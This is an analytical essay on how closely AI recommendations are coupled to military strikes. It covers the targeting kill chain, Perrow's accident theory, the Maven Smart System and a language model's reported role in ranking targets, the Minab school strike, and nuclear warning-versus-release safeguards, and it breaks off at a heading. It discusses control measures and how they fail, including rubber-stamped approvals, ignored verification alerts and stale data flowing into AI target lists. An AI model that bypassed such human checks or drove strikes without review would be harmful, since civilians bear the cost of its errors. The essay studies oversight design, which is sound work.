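# How to Loosen the Link Between AI Advice and Military Action

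## Coupling, and the path from a recommendation to a strike

A military decision-support system is software that gathers information and recommends actions, while a person or another system decides. Armed forces use these systems to find and rank targets and to propose plans. Some newer ones, such as the US military's Maven Smart System, contain AI models. These can include language models, which produce text, including plans and instructions for other software. A recommendation must pass through people, networks and machines before it becomes a strike, and its speed depends on how closely they rely on one another.

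Coupling is how quickly and directly a change or fault in one part of a system forces a change in another. Loose coupling leaves some slack, in which a person or a device may notice an error and stop it, while tight coupling leaves none. Armed forces have good reasons to remove this slack, since targets move and enemies shoot first. The design problem is to keep some slack where it catches errors, without adding more delay than a commander will accept.

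### One target through the kill chain

The kill chain is the series of steps from detecting a target to striking it and assessing the result. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's joint targeting manual, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), names six steps for use during operations: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The fourth step covers a great deal, and an actual target record helps explain it. The slide set *Targeting* (Van Hoofstat, 2017) shows a record for a headquarters whose loss would weaken a force's ability to attack civilians in Tripoli. In only a few lines, the record gives a target number, a description, the sources of the intelligence, a weapon (the Mk-82 bomb), a desired effect ("neutralize"), a collateral-damage level and a restriction to attack at night.

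First, an aircraft's targeting pod or a special forces team detects something that may matter, and staff decide whether to pursue it, pass it to slower planning, keep watching or drop it. If they pursue it, they turn more sensors on it, confirm what it is, and fix its position precisely enough for a weapon. They also estimate how long it will stay open to attack. A vehicle, unlike a headquarters, may be gone in minutes, and if the sensors lose it the staff must fix its position again. A subordinate commander then nominates the target for the joint force commander's prioritised list.

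Operations staff then review the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. Military lawyers advise, and specialists estimate the harm to civilians. The headquarters in Van Hoofstat's slides is at level 5, where staff estimate casualties, and is marked "D:250, N:12". This appears to mean 250 casualties by day and 12 by night, which would explain the restriction. Weapon pairing matches a bomb or other means to the effect the commander wants, and the whole file goes up for approval.

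After a target is approved, someone with release authority (the right and the technical ability to order a weapon's use) must give the order, and it must reach a crew who understand it. The Joint Chiefs want checks on the target's identity to continue throughout the engagement, in case something on the ground changes the decision. The commit point is the moment after which nobody can stop or undo the action. For a free-falling bomb, it comes when the bomb leaves the aircraft; until then, a commander can call the crew back. Assessment, the last step, can start the chain again, because a confirmed miss may lead to a second attack.

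An AI model may advise at every one of these steps, and at each of them a different kind of error can travel onward.

| Step | Advice a model may give | An error that could travel onward |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Flags an object in imagery or signals | A lorry flagged as a rocket launcher |
| Identification | Compares sources and scores the match | One old report counted twice |
| Nomination | Ranks targets, drafts the case for each | A site of no military use high on the list |
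| Legal and collateral review | Searches restricted lists, estimates casualties | An estimate far too low |
| Weapon pairing | Proposes weapon, aim point and timing | The night-only restriction missing |
| Approval | Summarises the file for the commander | Doubts absent from the summary |
| Release (commit point for a free-falling bomb) | Reports changes at the target | A warning that comes too late |
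| Assessment | Judges damage from images | A hit read as a miss, and a second strike |

Most of the slack is between nomination and approval. The Joint Chiefs concede that this stretch "can be time-consuming" because staff have so many requirements to satisfy, and they let staff run steps in parallel to save time. They also describe a much shorter chain, in which a single aircraft with both sensors and weapons may carry out every step itself, with much less coordination and approval. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* explains that this speed is needed because some targets are fleeting and offer great effects or pose great danger to friendly forces. The short chain does not require AI, but AI can make the longer chain more like it.

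### Perrow's two dimensions

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed the standard account of why coupling matters. *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia entry on the theory, sorts systems along two dimensions, one of which is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot wait, the steps run in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and the only buffers are those that designers built in. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay steps, change their order, or find substitutes that nobody had planned for.

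The other dimension is interactive complexity, the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. It rises when parts share a component or feed back into one another, and when operators see the process only through indirect readings.

A system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, because when a part fails, people understand what is happening but can't stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another dean can stand in for an absent one and a bad decision can be delayed or reversed. Perrow worried about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In these, two or more small failures interact in a way that no designer anticipated. The combination bypasses the safeguards and confuses the operators, and tight coupling spreads the damage before they understand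 what is happening. Since people build nothing perfectly, Perrow held that such systems will eventually have accidents of this kind, however hard everyone tries to prevent them. He called them normal accidents, meaning that they are inevitable, though he thought them rare.

Perrow's model was the accident at Three Mile Island, where four things failed. Three of them had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. By Perrow's account, the staff could easily have coped with any one of these failures. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators followed their training and cut back the high-pressure injection of water, which made matters worse. Over half of the core melted. The rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident hadn't noticed what the others had missed. No single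 fault explains the accident, and operator error is the weakest explanation.

Perrow applied his theory narrowly. He did not count Bhopal, Chernobyl or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as normal accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes in each. He also admitted that the year 2000 computer failures stayed isolated, which suggested to him that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* criticises the theory as too pessimistic and proposes a different systems approach to safety. In support of the theory, Perrow cites Scott Sagan, who studied accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system and found that it fitted them better than a more optimistic rival theory, which relies on training, learning from experience and a strong safety culture.

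The case for slack does not depend on the outcome of that dispute over whether accidents are inevitable. Mistaking a lorry for a launcher is a single error, the kind Perrow thought far more common than normal accidents, and people can catch that kind of error too during a pause before weapons release.

Slack may also fail to help, because it works only if whoever uses it can see something that the earlier steps got wrong. Perrow's entry describes a friendly-fire case, which Scott Snook studied, in which two US fighters shot down two helicopters full of peacekeeping officials. The weather was clear and the helicopters were on an announced flight plan. The pilots had time to check, and they challenged the helicopters by radio and flew past once to look, but they still reached the wrong conclusion.

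Perrow's chart puts military early warning in the same corner as nuclear plants, but puts "military adventures" with universities. The Strategy Bridge's *The Failed Thermostat* (2018) takes the second placement to mean that military operations are complex but loosely coupled, and that Perrow thought decentralised control suited them best. This seems right for a campaign, since units can wait, take another route or improvise. It is much less obviously right for an aircraft that finds, identifies and strikes on its own, or for software that passes a detection straight to a weapon-pairing tool. Kill chains like these belong closer to nuclear plants on the chart.

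### Two meanings of "loose coupling"

Software engineers use "loose coupling" to mean something different, and the difference matters here because much of a modern kill chain is software. They call two programs loosely coupled when the programs connect through a simple interface, such as a fixed message format, and neither depends on the other's inner workings, so a team can rewrite one without changing the other. Perrow's sense is about time and sequence, specifically whether one part can carry on while the other is late, wrong or absent. A system can be loosely coupled in the engineers' sense and still have no slack in Perrow's.

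Loose coupling in the software sense can even reduce loose coupling in Perrow's sense, because engineers connect the parts that are easy to connect. An outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in October 2025 is an example. Many AWS services rely on a shared database, DynamoDB, which they reach over the network through a published interface. AWS traced the outage to a latent defect in the automation that manages the database's network addresses, which left programs unable to find the database. InfoQ (2025) lists the services that went down with it, including the launch of new virtual servers and two services that run customers' code. The database trouble lasted just under three hours, but new servers in the region failed to launch for almost eight hours more, until 10:36 the next morning. These services could use the database without knowing how it worked inside, but they needed its answers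 at once and had no way to do without them.

The target file raises the same issue. The Joint Chiefs require staff to produce final target data in a format that the engaging system can use. This is good engineering, and it spares officers from retyping coordinates. But it also makes it easy to remove the officer from the process, which would remove a chance to notice that the coordinates are wrong.

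Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, recommends building systems from modules, which need interfaces, so simple interfaces are not in themselves the problem. He wants modules so that a failure in one does not cascade through the rest, but an interface alone does not prevent that. Someone also has to decide what each module does when another sends it bad data or no data.

### Who decides, and how fast

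Perrow also left commanders with a dilemma. Tightly coupled systems need central control because events move fast and only the people at the top see the whole system, but complex systems need local control because only the people on the spot can make sense of small, odd failures. He doubted that an organisation could do both. Two later attempts to apply his theory to military command reached different conclusions.

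Around 2000 a school of military thought held that if data links connected every unit to every other, units would share one picture of the situation and coordinate among themselves without waiting for orders. Its advocates called such a force "loosely coupled", meaning that each unit was free to act locally. Eric-Hans Kramer (2016), in *Have ICT innovations turned the principle of “organizational choice” into the principle*, restates an objection that he and Bart van Bezooijen raised in 2014. They argue that decentralised command works only where units depend weakly on one another. A force of specialised units, such as drone crews and artillery batteries, fails that condition because hardly any of them can finish a task alone. Faster links then make matters worse by removing slack, since "being quicker is a form of tighter coupling".

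The number of possible links also grows faster than the number of units, since *n* units can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A Dutch task force in Afghanistan had 49 units, so connecting each to every other would have made 1,176 links. Grouping the same force into 4 larger units would have reduced the number of links between units to 6.

Kramer's evidence comes from a drone unit in that task force. The unit had trained at home in airspace closed to other traffic, and in Afghanistan one of its drones nearly hit an Apache helicopter after launch. The control tower did not know that the drone's engine made it impossible to take off at an exact time. Intelligence staff did not know that its camera was black and white and so could not pick out a red car. Kramer concedes that the unit was an odd fit and that the task force was never fully networked, so the case is not a good test of the idea. He draws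 a narrower and more convincing conclusion, that better links would not have helped people who did not yet know what to ask one another.

Major Gregory Galey, an air battle manager in the US Air Force, approaches Perrow from the opposite direction in *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment* (2026). He proposes coupling information tightly and authority loosely, so that everyone sees the same picture and subordinate commanders can act on it without asking permission. He points to the Battle of Britain, when radar stations and ground observers fed a common picture to all of Fighter Command while local sector stations decided when to launch fighters and where to send them. He would keep central approval only for decisions that involve a high risk of escalation, very scarce assets, or irreversible strategic consequences.

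Galey wants looser coupling for the sake of speed. Approval from above takes time, and an enemy can stop a force that waits for it by jamming the link to headquarters. His historical cases are all successes, which limits what they can prove, and he does not discuss AI. If an AI model helps to compile the shared picture, one wrong identification reaches every unit at the same moment, and the units can strike without approval from the headquarters that might have questioned it. Loosening the link between headquarters and the unit therefore tightens the link between the picture and the weapon. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what other checks remain between the picture and the weapon.

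### Five design choices and three questions

Human review is the buffer people usually name, but it is a weak one when the reviewer's whole job is to approve, as Mikey Dickerson, a former head of the U.S. Digital Service, argued in Military Times. Designers can add slack in at least five other places.

Designers can separate advice from release authority, so that the system that recommends a strike cannot order one. They can restrict a model to typed actions, which are outputs from a fixed list, and engineers set the type and limits of each field in advance. A gate outside the model then passes or stops each action. Designers can also put a firebreak between networks, a deliberate gap that data crosses only by a controlled route. Delay and reversibility give people time to change their minds, and move the commit point, after which the strike can't be called off, closer to the moment of impact.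 A system can also have a fallback mode, a simpler way of operating if a part fails or its supplier withdraws it, though changing modes has its own dangers, as Patriot air-defence crews learned in 2003.

Each of these five safeguards adds parts to the system, and Perrow warned in *Normal Accidents* that precautions can create new kinds of accident by making a system more complex. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown. A safeguard therefore needs the same scrutiny as the thing it guards, and three questions are enough to examine all five.

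Evaluating a safeguard means asking which errors it stops, which it lets through or adds, and how much delay and lost opportunity it causes. A gate may reject coordinates outside the area of operations but pass those of the wrong building inside it. The effect of a delay depends on the target as much as on the safeguard. Waiting for darkness to strike the headquarters in Tripoli took some hours and, if the figures mean what they seem to, cut the expected casualties from 250 to 12, but a rocket launcher on the back of a lorry would have been driven away in that time.

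## The Maven Smart System and the case for speed

The US military's main tool for catching targets before they get away is the Maven Smart System, software that combines surveillance data on one screen and proposes what to strike. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind it, began in 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) credits the project with two innovations: algorithms that pick out objects in drone video and other imagery, and a single display for all the feeds. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir replaced it. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that every US combatant command now uses the system.

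### What goes in and what comes out

Manson described the display as "Google Earth for war" in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. White dots mark places on a map, and each dot carries details such as its coordinates, what is there, and whether it is friend or foe. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) lists satellite images, drone video, radar data and signals intelligence among the inputs. Maven uses these to classify targets, recommend weapons and generate strike plans, so it gives advice at most steps of the kill chain between detection and approval. Staff plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping in one program. This condenses hours or days of work into minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

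Language models came later. Military Times reports that Claude, a model made by Anthropic, ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not create targets directly. Even the smaller role gives Claude some influence, because how a long list is sorted affects what a busy commander looks at. An article in War on the Rocks calls this the "triage trap".

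GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (May 2026) reports Manson's account that more than 179 data feeds flow into Maven. She says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. Processing a target does not mean approving or striking it.

The system's largest test so far began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. In the first 24 hours, Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a total of 13,000 targets by the one-month mark, while the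 Trump administration's figure on the war's 32nd day was 11,000.

Officially, people approve every strike. In a statement broadcast in Democracy Now!'s *Speeding Up the "Kill Chain"*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the US campaign, said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot and what not to shoot". But Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first, came round to it, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them.

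That is one soldier's experience, but witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that, more generally, human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An attentive reviewer would have many errors to catch, since Maven identifies objects with roughly 60% accuracy, according to Pentagon data reported by Military Times.

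### The case for moving faster

Deciding slowly about a fleeting target in effect means letting it go. If the target is a rocket launcher about to fire on a town, letting it go may kill more civilians than a hasty strike would.

Faster planning also takes fewer people. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in March 2026 that planning for about 1,000 targets in the second Gulf War had taken 50 to 100 people six months. In the Iran war, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Taken literally, his figures imply that the labour per target fell more than a thousandfold. Sankar's company sells the software, though, and planning an invasion involves much more than drawing up a target list. The comparison therefore probably overstates Maven's advantage, but even a small fraction of that saving would be large.

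Fast analysis can also free up time for careful review. If finding a target takes an hour less, a lawyer or an image analyst could spend that hour questioning the choice of target. An article in War on the Rocks proposes a second AI system to act as a permanent critic, testing each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. This system could also remind commanders of precedents and of allies' sensitivities. On this view, a military can have both speed and oversight if it redesigns the oversight. The article concedes, however, that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

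The opponent is accelerating too. If one side takes a day to decide and the other takes an hour, the slower side will keep striking places that the enemy has already left. This argument underlies the AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026 for the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself. Hegseth writes that "speed wins" and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which usually means how well an AI system does what its makers and users intend.

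The strategy turns this judgment into orders. Contractors must be able to supply new AI models within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not set in statute. Agent Network, one of seven priority projects, is to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Officials must report monthly on how quickly these projects deploy AI and how long their operational cycles take. The strategy also calls for measures of usage and "mission impact", but its unclassified text does not require a count of mistaken targets.

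Hegseth's argument treats two kinds of speed as one: how quickly a military adopts and improves its software, and how quickly it moves from a detection to a strike. Competition is a good reason to update software quickly, since a force with two-year-old models may lose to one with new ones. It is a weaker reason to strike quickly, because a force can install the latest model within a month and still take an hour to review what the model proposes. Hegseth also gives no evidence for his comparison of the two risks. That comparison surely depends on the task, since imperfect alignment matters much less in software that sorts supply requests than in software that ranks targets.

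War on the Rocks treats matching adversaries' capabilities as the minimum for Western forces. It argues that democracies also draw strength from restraint, which holds alliances together and keeps voters behind a war. In its example, an enemy commander who is a lawful target is in a compound near a site of great cultural importance. He is about to move, and he is also in secret ceasefire talks. A faster system would find him sooner, but it would not settle whether killing him is worth the collapse of the talks.

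Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nearly nine months after the first strikes of the war, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz. These attacks show that hitting 1,000 targets in a day is a poor measure of success. They do not prove that speed was useless, because nobody can say how a slower campaign would have gone.

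### Where the hours go

Speeding up one step of a process can save no more time than that step takes. Suppose it takes six hours to get from a detection to a strike, and analysis takes two of them. Legal review, approval, briefing a crew and flying to the target take the other four. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, it takes 12 minutes and the whole cycle falls to 4.2 hours, a saving of 30%, and even instant analysis would only cut the cycle to four hours.

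Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a step takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the new total is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* times the old one. Here *p* is one third and *s* is 10, which gives 0.7.

A 15-minute check by someone who looks at the evidence afresh would lengthen the cycle from 4.2 hours to 4.45, or about 6%. The cycle would still be a quarter shorter than it was before the AI was introduced. The check might add no time if staff did it while the aircraft was on its way.

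This reasoning depends on the proportions, as two variations on the invented example show.

| Case | Original cycle | With analysis ten times faster | With a 15-minute check | Added by the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned strike, analysis takes 2 of 6 hours | 6 hours | 4.2 hours | 4.45 hours | 6% |
| Planned strike, analysis takes 5.5 of 6 hours | 6 hours | 1.05 hours | 1.3 hours | 24% |
| Missile defence, analysis takes 1 of 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 2.1 minutes | 17.1 minutes | Over 700% |

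The argument fails for missile defence, because the missile lands long before the check is over. People have to do any checking in advance, when they set the conditions under which the system may fire. War on the Rocks notes that automated air defences already complete engagements without human intervention, but only within narrow limits that people have fixed beforehand.

A percentage can also mislead when the target has a deadline. If a launcher will leave in 4.3 hours, a check that lengthens the cycle from 4.2 to 4.45 hours lets it escape, even though the check adds only 6%.

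In the Iran campaign, the supply of aircraft, munitions and approvals seems more likely to have set the pace than the supply of suggested targets. The counts for the first month work out at roughly 340 to 430 targets a day, while Maven could process 5,000 a day with language models and about 1,000 without them. The comparison is rough, because staff may look at many candidates for each one they strike.

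War on the Rocks divides the first day by a thousand strikes and arrives at about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. That is the average interval between strikes, not the time available for each decision, because many teams can work at once and staff can prepare targets before a war begins. If 20 teams had shared the first day's work, each would have had nearly half an hour per target. The main burden of checking at this scale is labour, since spending 15 minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 250 person-hours.

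### When the later stages cannot keep up

Unless the military funds more reviewers, faster analysis gives each one more work. *Inducing and Mitigating a Self-Reinforcing Degradation in Decision-making Teams* (Hubbard, Kott and Martin, 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of what happens next. The model starts from a well-supported finding in experimental psychology that people make more mistakes when they must decide faster. The relation is S-shaped. Errors stay rare while people have enough time, climb steeply around a threshold, and level off once nearly every decision is wrong.

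The model has a headquarters and a field force. In each round the headquarters receives *u* new orders from above, along with requests for help from the field. It makes *x* decisions, and a fraction *f*(*x*) of them are wrong. Correct commands cause no further work, but each wrong one creates *K* new requests, which return to the headquarters and add to its load. The load can hold steady only where

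*x* = *u* + *K* · *x* · *f*(*x*).

The error fraction is *f*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*x* − *a*)/*b*)), where *a* is the load at which half the decisions are wrong and *b* sets how gradual the threshold is.

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 100, *b* is 10 and *K* is 1.5, so that every two mistakes create three new problems. With 60 new orders a round, the headquarters settles at about 62 decisions, of which 2% are wrong. With 70 new orders, an increase of one sixth, it never settles. As the mistakes create more work, the load climbs from 70 to 75, then to 79, 82, 88 and 100, by which point half the decisions are wrong. The load keeps rising after that, and most decisions are wrong.

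When Hubbard and colleagues simulated a hierarchy of several headquarters, performance stayed almost level as the load grew, then again collapsed suddenly. The trouble also spread, because an overloaded unit sent more questions to its superiors, who then made more mistakes in their orders to everyone else. A commander who adds AI to the front of the chain and sees no harm at first may therefore get little warning before reaching the limit.

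They present this as a way to spot possible problems, not to predict how any real organisation will behave. They also admit that there is little good evidence of the trade-off between speed and accuracy in complex team decisions. Targeting differs from their model because some mistakes may create no new work. If a bomb misses a radar, the radar still has to be dealt with, but destroying the wrong building may not lead to another request. Reviewers can then become steadily less accurate without any rise in workload to alert them, especially if they cope by clicking "accept".

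Several of the paper's remedies reduce the load on headquarters but weaken human review of AI recommendations. Under command by negation, subordinates act unless a superior forbids it. This leaves fewer decisions for the top but lets a bad recommendation through whenever the superior is too busy to object. Moving tasks from struggling units to those with spare capacity lets the organisation bear a heavier load, but it still collapses eventually. The simplest remedy, shedding excess load, suits AI targeting best. A headquarters that can properly review 300 targets a day should accept only 300, even if the software can supply more.

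### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Supporters of military AI also claim that it makes strikes more accurate and so spares civilians. Evidence is scarce because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. In one exception, Centcom's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped identify the targets of a set of US strikes in Iraq. According to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty in those strikes.

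In November 2026 Airwars published a broader study with The Intercept. Manson had reported that Maven's algorithms reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. The journalist Namir Shabibi used Airwars' existing records of alleged US strikes in Somalia to compare the two years before that date with the two years after it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

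Most of that increase came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, so greater harm per strike accounts for only about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The change from one in seven to one in five is based on small numbers, roughly 9 strikes in the first period and a little over 30 in the second. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

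Another possible explanation is that, shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where looser rules for strikes applied. Shabibi acknowledges this, and also that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases to draw significant conclusions. In the version for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) therefore claims only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or improved accuracy. That seems right. The figures are a fair answer to the claim that AI has already made strikes safer, but they don't show that it made them more dangerous.

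On another occasion, US Africa Command, which is responsible for operations in Somalia, said that its casualty assessments can differ from those of outside groups because they draw on intelligence that the public cannot see, according to Garowe Online's *US military admits civilian casualties during Somalia airstrikes*.

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha in Syria. Most of the surveillance was on the compound, but according to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor, Barakat, says he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

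If Barakat's account is true, the algorithm correctly detected a vehicle, and people misidentified it. A moving vehicle near a raid is the sort of fleeting target for which the case for speed is strongest, and better detection gave the commander one more decision to make in the middle of a battle.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the compound of the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation that NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises. UN and Iranian officials put the total at 168 or more. Much of the public account of the causes of the strike comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

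The land had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. Some US intelligence analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military. Staff fed that listing into Maven along with other possible targets, and Maven's recommended targets for the first day included the site.

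A gap between two systems did harm here because it held back a correction. A looser link helps between a recommendation and a weapon, but an analyst who knows that a building is a school should have the most direct link possible to the database that lists it as a base.

On the officials' account, AI therefore played a part. Nothing in the reporting suggests that software mistook a school playground for a military site. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting also does not show an AI system independently deciding to attack a school. Former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame, for supplying stale data.

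Bloomberg's sources also said that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that neither the data nor the job of finding flaws in the intelligence was its responsibility, and that nothing pointed to a failure in its software. The company has since reportedly changed the software to look for such inconsistencies. It is not known whether Claude ranked this target or drafted the legal case for it.

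The military has said little. Hegseth told an interviewer in March that, unlike Iran, "we never target civilians", and Centcom declined to discuss AI's role while the investigation continued, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but a Pentagon official said it was still going on and there were "no updates to announce". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

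The case for speed does not fit Minab well. The building had stood there for years and could not move. Although an opening attack must hit everything at once, before the enemy can respond, the United States chose the date. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming assault shortened the time for finalising targets. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, said that a rush to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as haste under attack.

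Staff cuts made the shortage of time worse. Hegseth had reduced the Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists by about 90%, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of the specialists reviewed the Minab site, and no rule required them to. If each target took 15 minutes to check, ten people working eight hours a day could have checked a list of 1,000 in just over three days, while one person would have needed a month.

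The target-development software also had an automatic safeguard that alerted staff to re-verify old intelligence, but the alerts could not stop a target from going forward. Three sources told CNN that officials repeatedly ignored the alerts for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

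## Nuclear command: keeping warning and advice apart from release

In US nuclear command, a warning cannot trigger a launch by itself. The staff who detect an attack report it to the president, but they do not hold the codes needed to order a launch. This is the reverse of the process before the Minab strike, in which alerts about old intelligence could not stop a target from going forward.

### From a warning to a launch

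Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine within about a minute of launch, and ground radars detect the missile some minutes later, when it rises above their horizon. Officers compare the two because they rely on different physics, so a fault that causes a false reading in one should not cause one in the other. North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command, then states how confident it is that an attack is under way.

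Around 1980, a warning could lead to three levels of telephone conference. In a missile display conference, duty officers evaluated a signal. In a threat assessment conference, more senior officers could order steps to protect their forces, such as starting bombers' engines. Only the third level, a missile attack conference, would have brought in the president.

The president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. An officer in the Pentagon's command centre reads out a challenge, and the president answers with a code from a card that he carries. This authentication proves who is giving the order, but not that the warning behind it is true.

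The Pentagon then sends a short coded message to the launch crews. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command for decades, described the next steps for land-based missiles. A crew compares the codes in the message with codes from a locked safe. If they match, two officers turn their keys at the same time, at positions too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew in another bunker must do the same.

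Requiring two officers is an example of the two-person rule. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or with the codes and parts that control it, and each person must know the task well enough to recognise a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. The rule doesn't apply to the president's own decision.

A permissive action link is a lock inside a bomb or warhead that prevents anyone from arming the weapon without a code held elsewhere. President Kennedy ordered these locks in 1962 for US nuclear weapons in Europe, many of which were on allied bases. A crew who wrongly believed that war had begun could not arm a locked weapon on their own.

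A false warning does not provide the president's reply, the crews' authentication codes, or the code for the lock. Even if an AI model took over NORAD's assessment and produced a confident, brilliantly argued report of an attack that wasn't happening, the president would still have to be persuaded. The link between warning and release is loose in Perrow's sense because the president can pause the process indefinitely.

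Locks work only if people use them as designed. Blair wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, disliked the delay the locks could cause and kept the unlocking codes for its Minuteman missiles at all zeros until 1977. The Air Force denies this. The submarine force relied on crew procedures until the late 1990s, when it added a control that requires a code from outside the boat.

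### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, traced the cause in *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (1981). Data from a test scenario, written to look like a convincing attack, had got into the computer handling live warnings.

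The alarm reached a threat assessment conference. Fighters took off from bases in the United States and Canada, missile crews received a preliminary warning, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. Meanwhile, officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly and asked what their sensors had detected. None had detected an attack, and the alarm was over in about six minutes. NORAD later moved its software testing to a separate site.

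Early on 3 June 1980, the screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles from submarines and, seconds later, many more. The staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's screens showed something different. Bomber crews started their engines, and the Pacific commander's airborne command post took off from Hawaii. Officers again checked with the sensor sites and ended the alert. The false reports returned three days later, while engineers were looking for the fault.

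The false alarm came from a failing computer chip worth 46 cents. NORAD tested its communication lines all day by sending messages in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The line had no proper check for corrupted messages, so the receiving computers displayed them as an attack.

Neither alarm led to a missile attack conference. Robert Gates, who later directed the CIA, wrote in his memoir that one alarm woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning, when his military aide called to report 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling President Carter when the aide called again to say that the other warning systems had detected nothing. The hour fits June 1980 better than November 1979, the date writers often give.

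These alarms were stopped because the sensors provided evidence that didn't pass through the faulty computer, and the codes gave officers time to check it. But the separation was incomplete, because the warnings still set aircraft moving. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Carter a worried message about the first alarm. A protective step that one side can easily reverse may look to the other like preparation for an attack.

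Alarms of some kind were also routine. In their 1980 report to the Senate, Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted 147 missile display conferences, held to evaluate possible threats, and four threat assessment conferences in 18 months. If a warning alone could have released weapons, safety would have depended on getting every one of these evaluations right.

The 1979 false alarm is a better guide to AI errors than the one in June 1980. In 1980, the numbers on the screens changed erratically, which made experienced officers suspicious. The test scenario behind the 1979 alarm was coherent, and a language model's mistaken summary is likely to be coherent too.

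### Perimeter

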